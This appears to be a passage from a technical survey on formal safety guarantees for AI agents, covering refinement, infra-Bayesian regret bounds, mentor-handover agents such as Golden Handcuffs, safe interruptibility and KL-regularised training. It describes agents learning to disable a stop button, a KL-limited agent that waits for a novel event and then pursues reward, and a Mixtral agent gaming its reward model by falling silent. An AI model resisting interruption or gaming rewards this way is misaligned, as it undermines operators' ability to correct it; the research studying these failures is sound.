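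One specification in this language requires a coin to land heads and tails with probability at least 1/3 each. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads refines it, as does one that alternates between 0.4 and 0.5. If a bet on heads pays 1, the specification guarantees an expected value of at least 1/3, and so does every refinement, because the minimum over a subset cannot be lower. Any lower bound on expected value that holds for the specification therefore also holds for the implementation.

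A credal-set hypothesis also allows every environment that stays within its sets. Such an environment refines the hypothesis, while the agent's program refines the guarantee. A program that guarantees 0.4 under the hypothesis therefore earns at least 0.4 on average in any such environment, including ones nobody has described.

In an earlier book, McIver and Morgan use sets of behaviours to avoid the idea of approximate refinement. They describe a coin as refining one that is "within 5% of being fair", rather than as refining a fair one with 95% probability. The tolerance becomes part of the specification, so the implementation either meets it or doesn't.

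The order of choices also affects the guarantee. If a program flips a fair coin and then demonically sets a second coin, the guaranteed probability that the two coins match is 0. If the demonic choice comes before the flip, the guaranteed probability is 0.5. Likewise, the agent that flips a coin to choose a colour guarantees 0.5 only if the contents of the urn cannot depend on how the coin lands.

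### AIXI as a maximin agent

The maximin rule does not determine whether an agent is computable. If each credal set contains a single distribution, infra-Bayesian choice reduces to Bayesian choice, as Aryal and colleagues confirm in their experiments. An infra-Bayesian agent whose only hypothesis is AIXI's universal mixture is therefore AIXI, which no program can compute.

AIXI is also a maximin agent in a less trivial sense. Wyeth and Hutter treat the mixture's missing probability as ignorance and form the credal set of all distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the mixture does. Their Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value over this set. AIXI with the recursive value function is therefore already pessimistic about the missing probability if 0 is the lowest possible reward.

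When every reward is above zero, treating missing probability as ignorance can be riskier than treating it as death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes that the environment continues with the lowest possible reward, which here is 1. Always taking action 2 is then worth

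$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\left(2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\right)=\tfrac43$$

so the agent prefers the action that may end the environment.

Negative rewards have the opposite effect. If some hypotheses include a reward of −L, the agent treats a stalled hypothesis as though it might give −L in every remaining cycle. Adding L to every reward then leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, because it treats no history as ending early. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem for nonnegative utilities then implies that a program can approach the agent's value from below. This result does not make the agent's actions computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee would need a new proof for this agent.

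Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One could instead look for a well-founded way to rescale the predictions so they sum to one.

### Regret bounds and the algorithms that achieve them

With a smaller class of hypotheses, an agent can be computable. In a *robust bandit* problem, the agent chooses an action in each round, known as an arm. The true hypothesis gives a credal set of outcomes for each arm, and an adversary chooses a distribution from the set for the chosen arm. The agent knows the reward for each outcome but not which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is

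$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_P[r]$$

where h* is the true hypothesis and V* is the most that an agent who knew h* could guarantee per round.

This benchmark is weaker than the usual one in adversarial learning, which is the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some problems, regret against the usual benchmark grows exponentially with the number of steps per episode. The weaker benchmark also makes the agent less cautious than the two-arm example suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once and the bound applies to each of them. If the class also contains the true hypothesis "arm 1 always pays with probability 0.7", the agent's average reward has to approach 0.7.

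*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for one type of robust bandit. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. The balls can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome, and it allows any expected outcome that satisfies them. A simple version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds.

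1. Keep a region of arms and average outcomes that the data so far support, starting with a very small one.
2. Choose the arm whose worst outcome in the region is best. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm instead.
3. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The region leaves out possibilities the agent has not yet seen, so the worst-case estimate is optimistic. If the estimate is accurate enough, the agent loses about √n in the block. If not, it may lose on the order of n, but the region then grows by at least a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times. The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n. With n = T^{2/3}, this is about T^{2/3}, ignoring logarithms, or 10,000 for a million rounds.

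A better version checks the outcomes during each block and ends the block early if they do not fit the region. This reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the authors' notes. No algorithm can do better than order √T, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which are known to have that limit.

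The theorem also assumes that the equations never describe a line or plane that is nearly tangent to the outcome ball. A line at distance 0.99 from the centre of a unit circle cuts off a chord of length 0.28. Moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks the chord to a single point, so near the edge a tiny error in the learned equations can greatly change the worst case.

In the following table, Õ means "at most of this order, ignoring logarithms".

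| Work | Setting | Regret after T rounds or episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear imprecise bandits | Õ(√T) | Explicit algorithm, no efficiency guarantee |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of H steps with S states and A actions | Õ(H√(S³AT)) | Not efficient |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear robust bandits with balls | Õ(√T) | Polynomial time |
| Aryal and colleagues | Small problems without states | Linear in T | Runs in experiments |

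A bound with a better rate is not always smaller in practice. The best earlier bound for the episodic problem was Õ(H²(SAT²)^{1/3}). Ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller only once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that threshold is 400 million episodes.

Constants can matter just as much. For ordinary linear bandits with D features and rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes a regret bound of D√(3072 T (ln T)³) + 2. With ten features, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 640 million rounds. A specification that requires only "regret of order √T" allows a program to behave arbitrarily badly for any fixed number of rounds, so it also has to state the constants and the number of rounds.

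### From statistical to computational guarantees

The bounds in the table are statistical. They limit how much reward an agent loses while it gathers data, but a program must also calculate its next action in time. Appel and Kosoy don't address this problem, but they ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T regret in the episodic setting. Kosoy and Pathak address it for bandits. They cite the view that efficient learning in environments outside the agent's hypothesis class is crucial for AI alignment, and describe their result as "a small step in that direction".

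They argue that requiring both polynomial running time and average regret that tends to zero is too weak a test, because almost any slow learner can pass it by delaying its calculations. Suppose a learner has average regret 1/√n after n rounds but needs $2^n$ steps to process them. Over T rounds, a program can run this learner on only the first log₂ T rounds, which takes about T steps, and use the result in all later rounds. Its average regret is about 1/√(log₂ T), which tends to zero. But after a million rounds it is still about 0.22, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about $2^{10000}$ rounds.

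Kosoy and Pathak therefore count a learner as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero. This rules out the delayed learner.

Few robust bandit problems are known to pass this test. Kosoy and Pathak prove that their problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. This is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope or the equations include a three-way product of hypothesis, arm and outcome. If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient.

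In each of these hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy for such an agent, but learning is still hard. So a fast planner would not be enough to turn a statistical guarantee into an efficient program.

Wyeth considers infra-Bayesianism the more promising approach to agents with limited computing power, but doubts that inventing algorithms one at a time will yield a good model of superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could have found better algorithms than its designers did. This objection is weaker if the specification is meant only for the system its designers build, but they then have to develop the theory far enough to serve as a blueprint.

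### Guarantees that no program can meet

No program can satisfy certain guarantees, just as no program can implement AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study the requirement that an agent eventually do as well as possible in every deterministic computable environment. The weak form requires the average shortfall from the best achievable value to tend to zero, so the agent may still make serious mistakes, but increasingly rarely.

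They prove that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak form. As in the proof that no program computes AIXI, they take any program P and build a computable environment in which it fails. The environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something P would not do, and 0 otherwise, so P always earns 0 where another policy could earn 1.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that a similar argument applies to programs that choose at random. The environment can, for example, reward whichever action the program is less likely to take.

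Lattimore and Hutter show that, for some ways of discounting the future, an uncomputable agent meets the weak requirement. In those cases the specification is consistent but has no computable refinement. They also prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, meets the weak requirement when the discount weight at cycle k is 1/(k(k + 1)).

A smaller class of environments can make the requirement achievable. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) construct agents that become optimal in any finite or compact class.

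Infra-Bayesian bounds avoid the impossibility result by requiring less. Suppose an agent's class includes the hypothesis "whatever you do, the reward is between 0 and 1". The environment that contradicts P satisfies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis has a V* of 0, so P has no regret under it and the guarantee is trivial. If the class also contained an exact description of that environment, V* for that description would be 1 and P's regret would be T. A program can therefore have a useful regret bound only if the class leaves out the environment that contradicts it.

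### Traps and delegation

Even a precise regret bound can allow early disasters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is 100 over 10,000 rounds, an agent can earn nothing in the first 100 rounds and still satisfy it. That may be acceptable for a website choosing advertisements, but not if each zero means a destroyed building. Asymptotic optimality also allows disasters. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can enter an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal, because from then on no policy could do better.

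In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) explains why learning alone cannot solve the problem. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns 0 from then on. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to try an action, and whichever it tries will earn it 0 forever in one of the two. Most theorems avoid this either by assuming that the environment has no such traps or by dividing time into episodes so that past mistakes don't carry over.

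Infra-Bayesian agents' pessimism makes catastrophes less likely but does not rule them out. Aryal and colleagues tested agents with two arms that gave a reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes gave a catastrophic reward of −1,000 instead. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in almost every one of about 100 rounds, losing an average of 0.4 each time.

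Kosoy's solution is to let the agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with probability above some ε. The advisor can therefore be safe but mediocre, so an agent that always delegates might get little reward. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor.

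1. Pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities on what the environment and the mentor do, and discard any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

If the true hypothesis is among those that remain, any action that passes the check in step 2 is one the real mentor might take, so it is not a trap. In the example with actions a and b, the agent delegates in the first round because the hypotheses disagree about what the mentor would do. The mentor takes a, which rules out the hypothesis that a is fatal, and from then on the agent can take a without delegating.

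Let γ be the discount factor, so that 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. On a scale where the best possible value is at most 1, Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1 the regret is below

$$C\left(N^6\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, t̄ measures the cost of mistakes that are not fatal, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about 10 times as many.

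With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about 550 billion rounds. Even then, it allows up to a 10% chance that the agent enters a trap at the start and loses everything, because the agent may have discarded the true hypothesis in step 3. A program can carry out the algorithm, so the theorem applies directly to the code. However, the theorem covers only finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that one of the N hypotheses describes the environment and the mentor exactly, an assumption that infra-Bayesian hypotheses were designed to relax.

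## Which safety properties carry over

Whether a safety theorem about an ideal agent also holds for a program depends on how the program is related to the agent and on the form of the theorem. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent never triggers certain events before a mentor does, while Kosoy's regret bound for delegating agents allows a small chance of a fatal mistake.

### Four forms of guarantee

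Suppose a robot works in a building with an outer door and a safe. Its designers might want any of these guarantees:

- Avoidance: the robot never opens the door before an operator has opened it.
- A probability bound: the robot opens the door within 1,000 cycles with probability at most 1%.
- Eventual good behaviour: the robot always returns to its dock in the end.
- A comparison between runs: nobody can tell from the robot's movements whether the safe holds money.

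The table shows, for each guarantee, what a program inherits if the ideal agent has it. T is the number of cycles, p is the ideal agent's bound on the probability of an event, and ε is an error per cycle.

| Relation to the ideal | Avoidance | Probability at most p | Eventual good behaviour | Comparison between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refines it exactly | Yes | Yes, if every permitted policy meets the bound | Yes | Only if removing runs cannot break it |
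| Refines a time-limited ideal exactly | As above, for theorems about the limited ideal | As above | As above | As above |
| Approaches it in the limit | No | No | Only with experience, if errors stop and early ones are reversible | No |
| Action probabilities within total variation distance ε | No, but a violation has probability at most Tε | At most p + Tε | With a deadline, failure becomes at most Tε more likely | Within 2Tε |
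| Each action at most 1 + ε times as likely | Yes | At most p(1 + ε)^T | With a deadline, failure becomes at most (1 + ε)^T times as likely | Within 2Tε |
| Predicts or earns nearly as well | No | No | No | No |
| Meets the guarantee itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the guarantee covers the whole program |

Exact refinement preserves avoidance and eventual good behaviour. If every behaviour the ideal allows has one of these properties, the program's behaviour has it too, because it is one of those the ideal allows. The same reasoning applies to a time-limited ideal, but someone must first prove that this ideal has the property.

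Approximation in the limit does not preserve safety properties that a single error can violate, because a program can open the door or reveal a secret early on and still converge to the ideal. If a robot's program acts exactly like the ideal from cycle 1,000 onwards, the robot will still return to its dock, provided that the ideal returns from any position and early errors have not already trapped or disabled the robot. Errors can also become rarer without ever stopping. For example, a program that errs independently with probability 1/t at cycle t will almost surely make infinitely many errors.

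The entries for total variation distance follow from running the program and the ideal side by side, as in the earlier argument about similar actions. Suppose the ideal's movements have the same probabilities whether the safe is full or empty. The probabilities of the program's movements are within Tε of the ideal's in each case, so they differ by at most 2Tε between the two cases.

If the program is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the ideal to take any action in a cycle, then events with probability 0 under the ideal also have probability 0 under the program, but only over a finite number of cycles. For example, suppose the ideal tosses a fair coin in every cycle, while the program chooses heads with probability 50.5%. No action is more than 1.01 times as likely under the program as under the ideal. Yet over infinitely many cycles, the share of heads tends to 50.5% with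 probability 1 under the program and with probability 0 under the ideal, where it tends to 50%.

Accurate predictions and high rewards guarantee none of the four safety properties. When two actions have nearly equal value, a small prediction error can change which one the agent takes. And if returning to the dock earns no reward, a robot that never returns is still optimal.

### Properties that compare runs

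Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system as the set of its possible runs, so a hyperproperty is a set of systems. Refinement removes some of the runs that a specification permits. They show that refinement is guaranteed to preserve a hyperproperty exactly when the hyperproperty is *subset-closed*, meaning that if a system has the property, so does any system formed by removing some of its runs.

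Secrecy in the earlier example of the secret bit is not subset-closed, because removing runs can make the printout depend on the secret.

The requirement "the agent does the same thing whether or not anyone is watching" is subset-closed, because a violation takes two runs that disagree, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. But a specification that lets the agent go left or right in either situation does not meet the requirement, so a program cannot inherit it from that specification. The designer has to add it to the specification.

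That requirement resembles what Clarkson and Schneider call *hypersafety*, where a finite set of finite records is enough to prove a violation. They prove that every safety hyperproperty is subset-closed. If two records are always enough to prove a violation, a tester can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the pair.

A limit on an average may not carry over to a refinement. Suppose a specification permits ten runs, nine with a response time of 0.5 seconds and one with 5 seconds. The mean is 0.95 seconds, which meets a limit of 1 second. A program that produces only the slow run refines the specification, but its mean is 5 seconds. A probability bound can fail in the same way unless the specification is a set of policies that each meet the bound.

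### How Golden Handcuffs prevents simple new events

Ebtekar and Cohen call their agent Golden Handcuffs. In each cycle, it works as follows.

1. Calculate the highest expected discounted reward under the universal mixture, where rewards range from −L to 1.
2. If this value is −1 or lower, let a mentor choose the action.
3. Otherwise, with a probability that falls over time, let a randomly chosen mentor act for a while, so that the agent can learn from it. In the main theorem this probability is $t^{-1/3}$ at cycle t, or 1% at cycle one million.
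4. In all other cases, take the action with the highest expected value.

The safety proof measures the novelty of a moment by its *stopping probability*. This is the chance that a program generated by coin flips, reading the history from the beginning, halts exactly at that moment. A moment has a high stopping probability if a short rule picks it out, such as "stop when the valve first opens". If a program of K(E) bits detects an event E, the first occurrence of E has a stopping probability of at least about $2^{-K(E)}$.

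The proof then combines these stopping programs with the agent's models of the world.

1. Take any model that fits the history and any program that halts exactly now. Combine them into a new model that copies the old one until the program halts and then gives a reward of −L forever. This adds only a fixed number of bits to the combined length.
2. The new model has made the same predictions as the old one so far, so the data cannot have ruled it out. Summing over all such pairs, the mixture gives "−L forever" a probability q of at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability.
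3. The agent's value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q. If q is at least 2/(L + 1), the value is at most −1, and a mentor takes over.
4. The same calculation applies to a history that ends with a proposed action. If the action would trigger E for the first time and L is large enough, its value is at most −1. The optimiser acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses this one.

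Suppose K(E) is 20 bits and the theorem's constant C is 10. Then L must be at least $2^{30}$, or about a billion, so a probability of about two in a billion that E leads to permanent disaster is enough to stop the optimiser.

Some protection remains after a mentor has triggered E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimiser can cause the nth occurrence only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}$$

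If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the optimiser cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences.

A large L also has drawbacks. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w$, where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment, which never gives negative rewards. With L = $2^{30}$, γ = 0.99 and w = $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 7 trillion. The agent also treats beneficial events like harmful ones, so it cannot be the first to cure a disease if a simple program can detect the cure.

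### What a time-limited alarm can miss

Like Solomonoff's prior, the stopping probability is lower semicomputable, so a program's running total for it can only rise. Once the total passes the threshold in the theorem, the moment is definitely novel, but a total below the threshold might still pass it later. An alarm program can therefore confirm that a moment is novel but cannot, in general, confirm that one is familiar.

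A robot has to act before this calculation ends. If it hands over to a mentor only when the alarm has confirmed novelty, it never hands over unnecessarily on this test, but it misses every event that takes too long to detect. If it hands over unless the alarm has confirmed familiarity, it hands over almost all the time. A robot that always hands over satisfies the guarantee, because its optimiser never acts, but it is no more capable than its mentors.

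A designer could instead limit the list of events. Suppose an alarm runs every program of up to 20 bits for a million steps on the history and each proposed action. It blocks an action if any program reports an event that has not happened before, and calls a mentor if it has blocked every action. There are about 2 million such programs, so checking one action takes about $2\times10^{12}$ steps, or 2 seconds on a computer that runs $10^{12}$ steps a second. With programs of up to 40 bits, the same check would take 25 days.

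This robot's optimiser is never the first to cause an event that the alarm can detect. The robot also hands control to the mentor at most about 2 million times, because whichever action the mentor takes triggers at least one listed event for the first time. But the guarantee does not cover a chemical leak that only a simulation of ten million steps would reveal. The optimiser may even choose the leak because the alarm has blocked the alternatives.

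### Restricting the claim to quickly decidable events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) includes a time limit in its theorem. The agent collects its models of the world, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent calls a mentor if its best worst-case value is 0. It also sometimes calls the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

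The agent considers only models that run within a chosen class of time and memory limits. If a model may use on the order of $t^3$ steps over t cycles, the theorem covers events that a program can decide in on the order of $t^2$ steps at cycle t. Checking for such an event in every cycle takes on the order of $t^3$ steps, so a model that includes the check still fits within the limit. The true environment must also fit within the limit.

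For each such event E, the class contains a "doom" model that matches the true environment until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. If the doom model is on the agent's list, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses an action with a positive value or, if there is none, calls the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E before it has happened is at most

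$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the doom model's weight divided by w. If w is $2^{-100}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, a risk of at most 1% requires 1 − β to be below about $10^{-38}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led actions could raise w first. If it rose to 1/2, 1 − β could be about $5\times10^{-9}$. In Golden Handcuffs, by contrast, the required L does not depend on w.

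Cohen and Hutter also give an algorithm for a nearly optimal version of the agent that plans over a limited number of cycles. The safety argument still holds for this version because the doom model gives zero reward from the moment E occurs, so causing E has a worst-case value of exactly 0 however short the horizon. A program can therefore have this guarantee without approximating AIXI, if the models' probabilities are fractions that a program can calculate. But the program would be far too slow. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the algorithm plans 459 cycles ahead, so it must consider about $10^{276}$ futures even with two actions and two percepts.

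The guarantee limits only what the agent itself causes, so an event can be certain to happen even if the agent is unlikely to trigger it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, E would be unlikely. With the agent in control, E happens with probability 1, whatever the value of β. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably does not make the final choice that triggers E. It brings the record close to the 99% threshold by choosing heads more often than tails, and a coin flip by the mentor then triggers E.

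### Preserving the decision to hand over

Replacing the universal mixture with a learned predictor can also make the agent call a mentor at the wrong times. Let b be the predictor's largest possible error in the probability of any event under any policy the agent considers. Returns lie between −L and 1, so the predictor's estimate of the agent's value is off by at most (L + 1)b. Suwandi concludes that an agent using the predictor makes the same decision about handing over to the mentor as the ideal agent if the ideal value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold. Any error in the agent's search for the best plan adds to the required distance.

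Suwandi also gives a conservative rule, which never skips a handover that the ideal would make. With a threshold of −1, it says:

$$\text{hand over if the estimated value}\le -1+(L+1)b$$

If L = $2^{30}$ and b is one in a billion, the robot hands over whenever the estimated value is at most about 0.07. If b is two in a billion, that limit rises to 1.15, and because no value exceeds 1, the robot never acts for itself.

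For the rule to be useful, (L + 1)b has to be below 2. Suwandi's planning bound says that b is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln2}{2}\,\eta}$ when the coverage ratio is 1, where η is the predictor's excess log loss in training. Together these give

$$\eta<\frac{8}{\ln2\,(L+1)^2}\approx\frac{11.5}{(L+1)^2}$$

For L = $2^{30}$, η must be below about $10^{-17}$ bits per episode. For comparison, double-precision arithmetic has a rounding error of about $10^{-16}$ for numbers near 1.

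This condition is derived here from two of Suwandi's results. It is sufficient but not necessary, because a less accurate predictor might also hand over at the right times, though these bounds would not prove it. It applies only to agents with a finite horizon and hypotheses that never stall. Meeting it also greatly limits when the robot can act. To guarantee that the robot acts when its ideal value is 0.9, η must be below about $2.6/(L+1)^2$.

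A coverage ratio of 1, the best case, holds only for the policy that generated the training data. A ratio of 100 divides the permitted η by 100. Golden Handcuffs requires L to be at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, so each extra bit in the description of E divides the permitted η by about four. For an event of 100 bits, again with C = 10, η must be below about $10^{-65}$.

### Handovers at rare histories

These figures apply to a decision at the start of an episode. After a history that training reaches with probability p, the excess loss can be as high as η/p, as it can for planning. In Suwandi's example, a warning light comes on with probability p. Once it is on, the ideal assigns probability 1 to the next percept being 0, while the predictor assigns it 1/2. The excess loss is p bits over the whole episode but 1 bit once the light is on. Making the light rarer reduces η towards zero without improving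 the predictor's accuracy after a warning.

Suwandi proves that if no history in a set is the beginning of another, the excess losses after each history, weighted by how often training reaches it, add up to at most the error budget η. The first history in each episode with an excess loss after it of more than 1,000η belongs to such a set, so fewer than one training episode in 1,000 reaches one of these histories. That is reassuring for routine decisions, but a fire may occur in only one episode in a million, so the excess loss could exceed 1,000η in every fire without violating the bound.

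### When handovers agree but safety does not

A program that always hands over at the right times can still be unsafe when it acts for itself. Suwandi shows this with the earlier tie between going left and going right. A tiny error there makes the program always fail in an environment where the ideal always succeeds. With a threshold of 0, neither hands over, because the ideal's value is 0.5 and the program's estimate is slightly higher.

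Suwandi notes that this example does not contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem. The theorem's proof also suggests what a program needs between handovers. An action that would trigger a simple event for the first time has an ideal value of −1 or less. If a program takes an action only when its estimated value is above −1 by more than the largest possible error, the program will never be the first to trigger such an event, even if its choices often differ from the ideal agent's. This argument needs a version of the theorem for the finite-horizon setting and an error bound for every action the program takes.

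Such a bound is hardest to obtain for actions that training never included. The safe response is to hand over, but the program must first detect that its training did not cover the action. The coverage ratio depends on the ideal mixture, and Suwandi does not claim that developers can estimate the ratio from an arbitrary dataset.

### Safe interruptibility

A developer can avoid these transfer problems by proving the property directly for the program. *Safely interruptible agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies whether a learning agent will learn to prevent or seek interruptions by its operator. For example, an agent that loses reward when someone presses its stop button might learn to disable the button.

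"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is already safely interruptible, and that a related algorithm called Sarsa needs only a simple change to become so. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Suppose a robot can take a corridor that leads to a reward of 10, but an operator stops it there half the time, and it then earns nothing. Another route earns 7 and has no interruptions. Sarsa averages over what actually happens next, so it values the corridor at 5 and learns to avoid it. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, so it still values the corridor at 10 and prefers it despite the interruptions.

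Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even uncomputable ideal agents can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments. Q-learning's guarantee of safe interruptibility has a separate proof, which uses a feature of the algorithm and does not require Q-learning to resemble the ideal agent.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

Many developers train language models to earn reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to a base model that imitates people. KL divergence here is the expected extra log loss from predicting the trained model's actions with the base model. If the base model is close to a careful person and the trained model is close to the base model, it may seem that the trained model will be careful too.

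Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a model can stay close to an imitator of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose a person never opens a door, an imitator opens it with probability 1%, and the trained model copies the imitator exactly. The imitator predicts the person well, with only 0.014 bits of extra log loss per decision, and the trained model's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the trained model's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does something the person never does. Closeness in this sense therefore does not carry through several layers the way exact refinement can, as in seL4.

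The problem is worse for an imitator based on Solomonoff induction. Suppose an event E has never happened. For every model of the person, there is another that agrees with it until E and then pursues nearly maximal reward. The second model's program is Δ bits longer, which covers a description of E, the reward function, a search for good plans and a number that the search needs. Both models have predicted the person's past behaviour equally well, so the imitator gives the reward-seeking models at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight.

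An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward while adding about Δ bits of KL divergence in total, even if the person would never behave that way. If Δ is 80 and the agent acts a million times, the divergence averages 0.00008 bits per action. More training data does not remove the problem, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

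An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of this argument. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the base model could not exceed 20 nats, or about 29 bits, per episode. The agent used most of this limit early in the episode to switch to silence, because the student then also said nothing, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a small total divergence can be enough for a lasting switch to a simple behaviour, but it does not test whether reward-seeking plans are simple.

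A limit on divergence from the trusted person would rule out actions that the person has zero probability of taking, but it would allow rare events to become common. With a budget of 10 bits, an event with a probability of one in a billion could rise to about 37%. Limiting total variation distance is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions this limit makes more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person.

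Their remedy is to use the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which never overestimates the probability of an action if the person's true policy is among its leading models. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The agent has to ask for help when the leading models disagree too much. Cohen and colleagues do not know how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of ordinary models where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

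## Programs that are part of the world they act on

The guarantees considered so far treat an agent as a policy and assume that it and its environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this to playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change the player. A running program can be changed by the world it acts on, because the physical machine it runs on is part of that world.

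### What a policy leaves out

A proof of refinement between policies cannot distinguish two programs that choose the same action at every history, even if only one is safe. Suppose programs A and B control a warehouse robot's brakes and apply them at the same histories, but A takes 0.01 seconds to respond and B takes 3 seconds. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second when a person steps out 1 metre ahead. It travels 2 centimetres before A applies the brakes, but it would travel 6 metres before B did, so it would hit the person. Both programs refine "brake whenever someone is in the way" because that specification measures time in cycles rather than seconds.

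Memory can cause a similar failure. If a third program answers as fast as A but stores 10 megabytes of images a second, it fills 100 gigabytes in under three hours and crashes. A program can also have physical side effects. If its response time depends on whether a safe holds money, the timing reveals whether the money is there, even though the program's movements do not.

Other parts of the world can alter the program too. In an agent modelled on Ebtekar and Cohen's, one flipped bit could change the sign of the penalty −L, and the agent would then seek the events it should avoid. People can also copy a program. Even if a theorem shows that one agent's risk of an accident is at most 1%, 300 independent copies could have a 95% chance of at least one.

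Designers can put some of these effects into the specification. Abadi and Lamport's definition leaves open what counts as visible, so the visible state could include a clock and a memory gauge. The proof then needs a model of the hardware and holds only if that model is right. A theorem about AIXI doesn't help with deadlines, because AIXI has unlimited computation between cycles.

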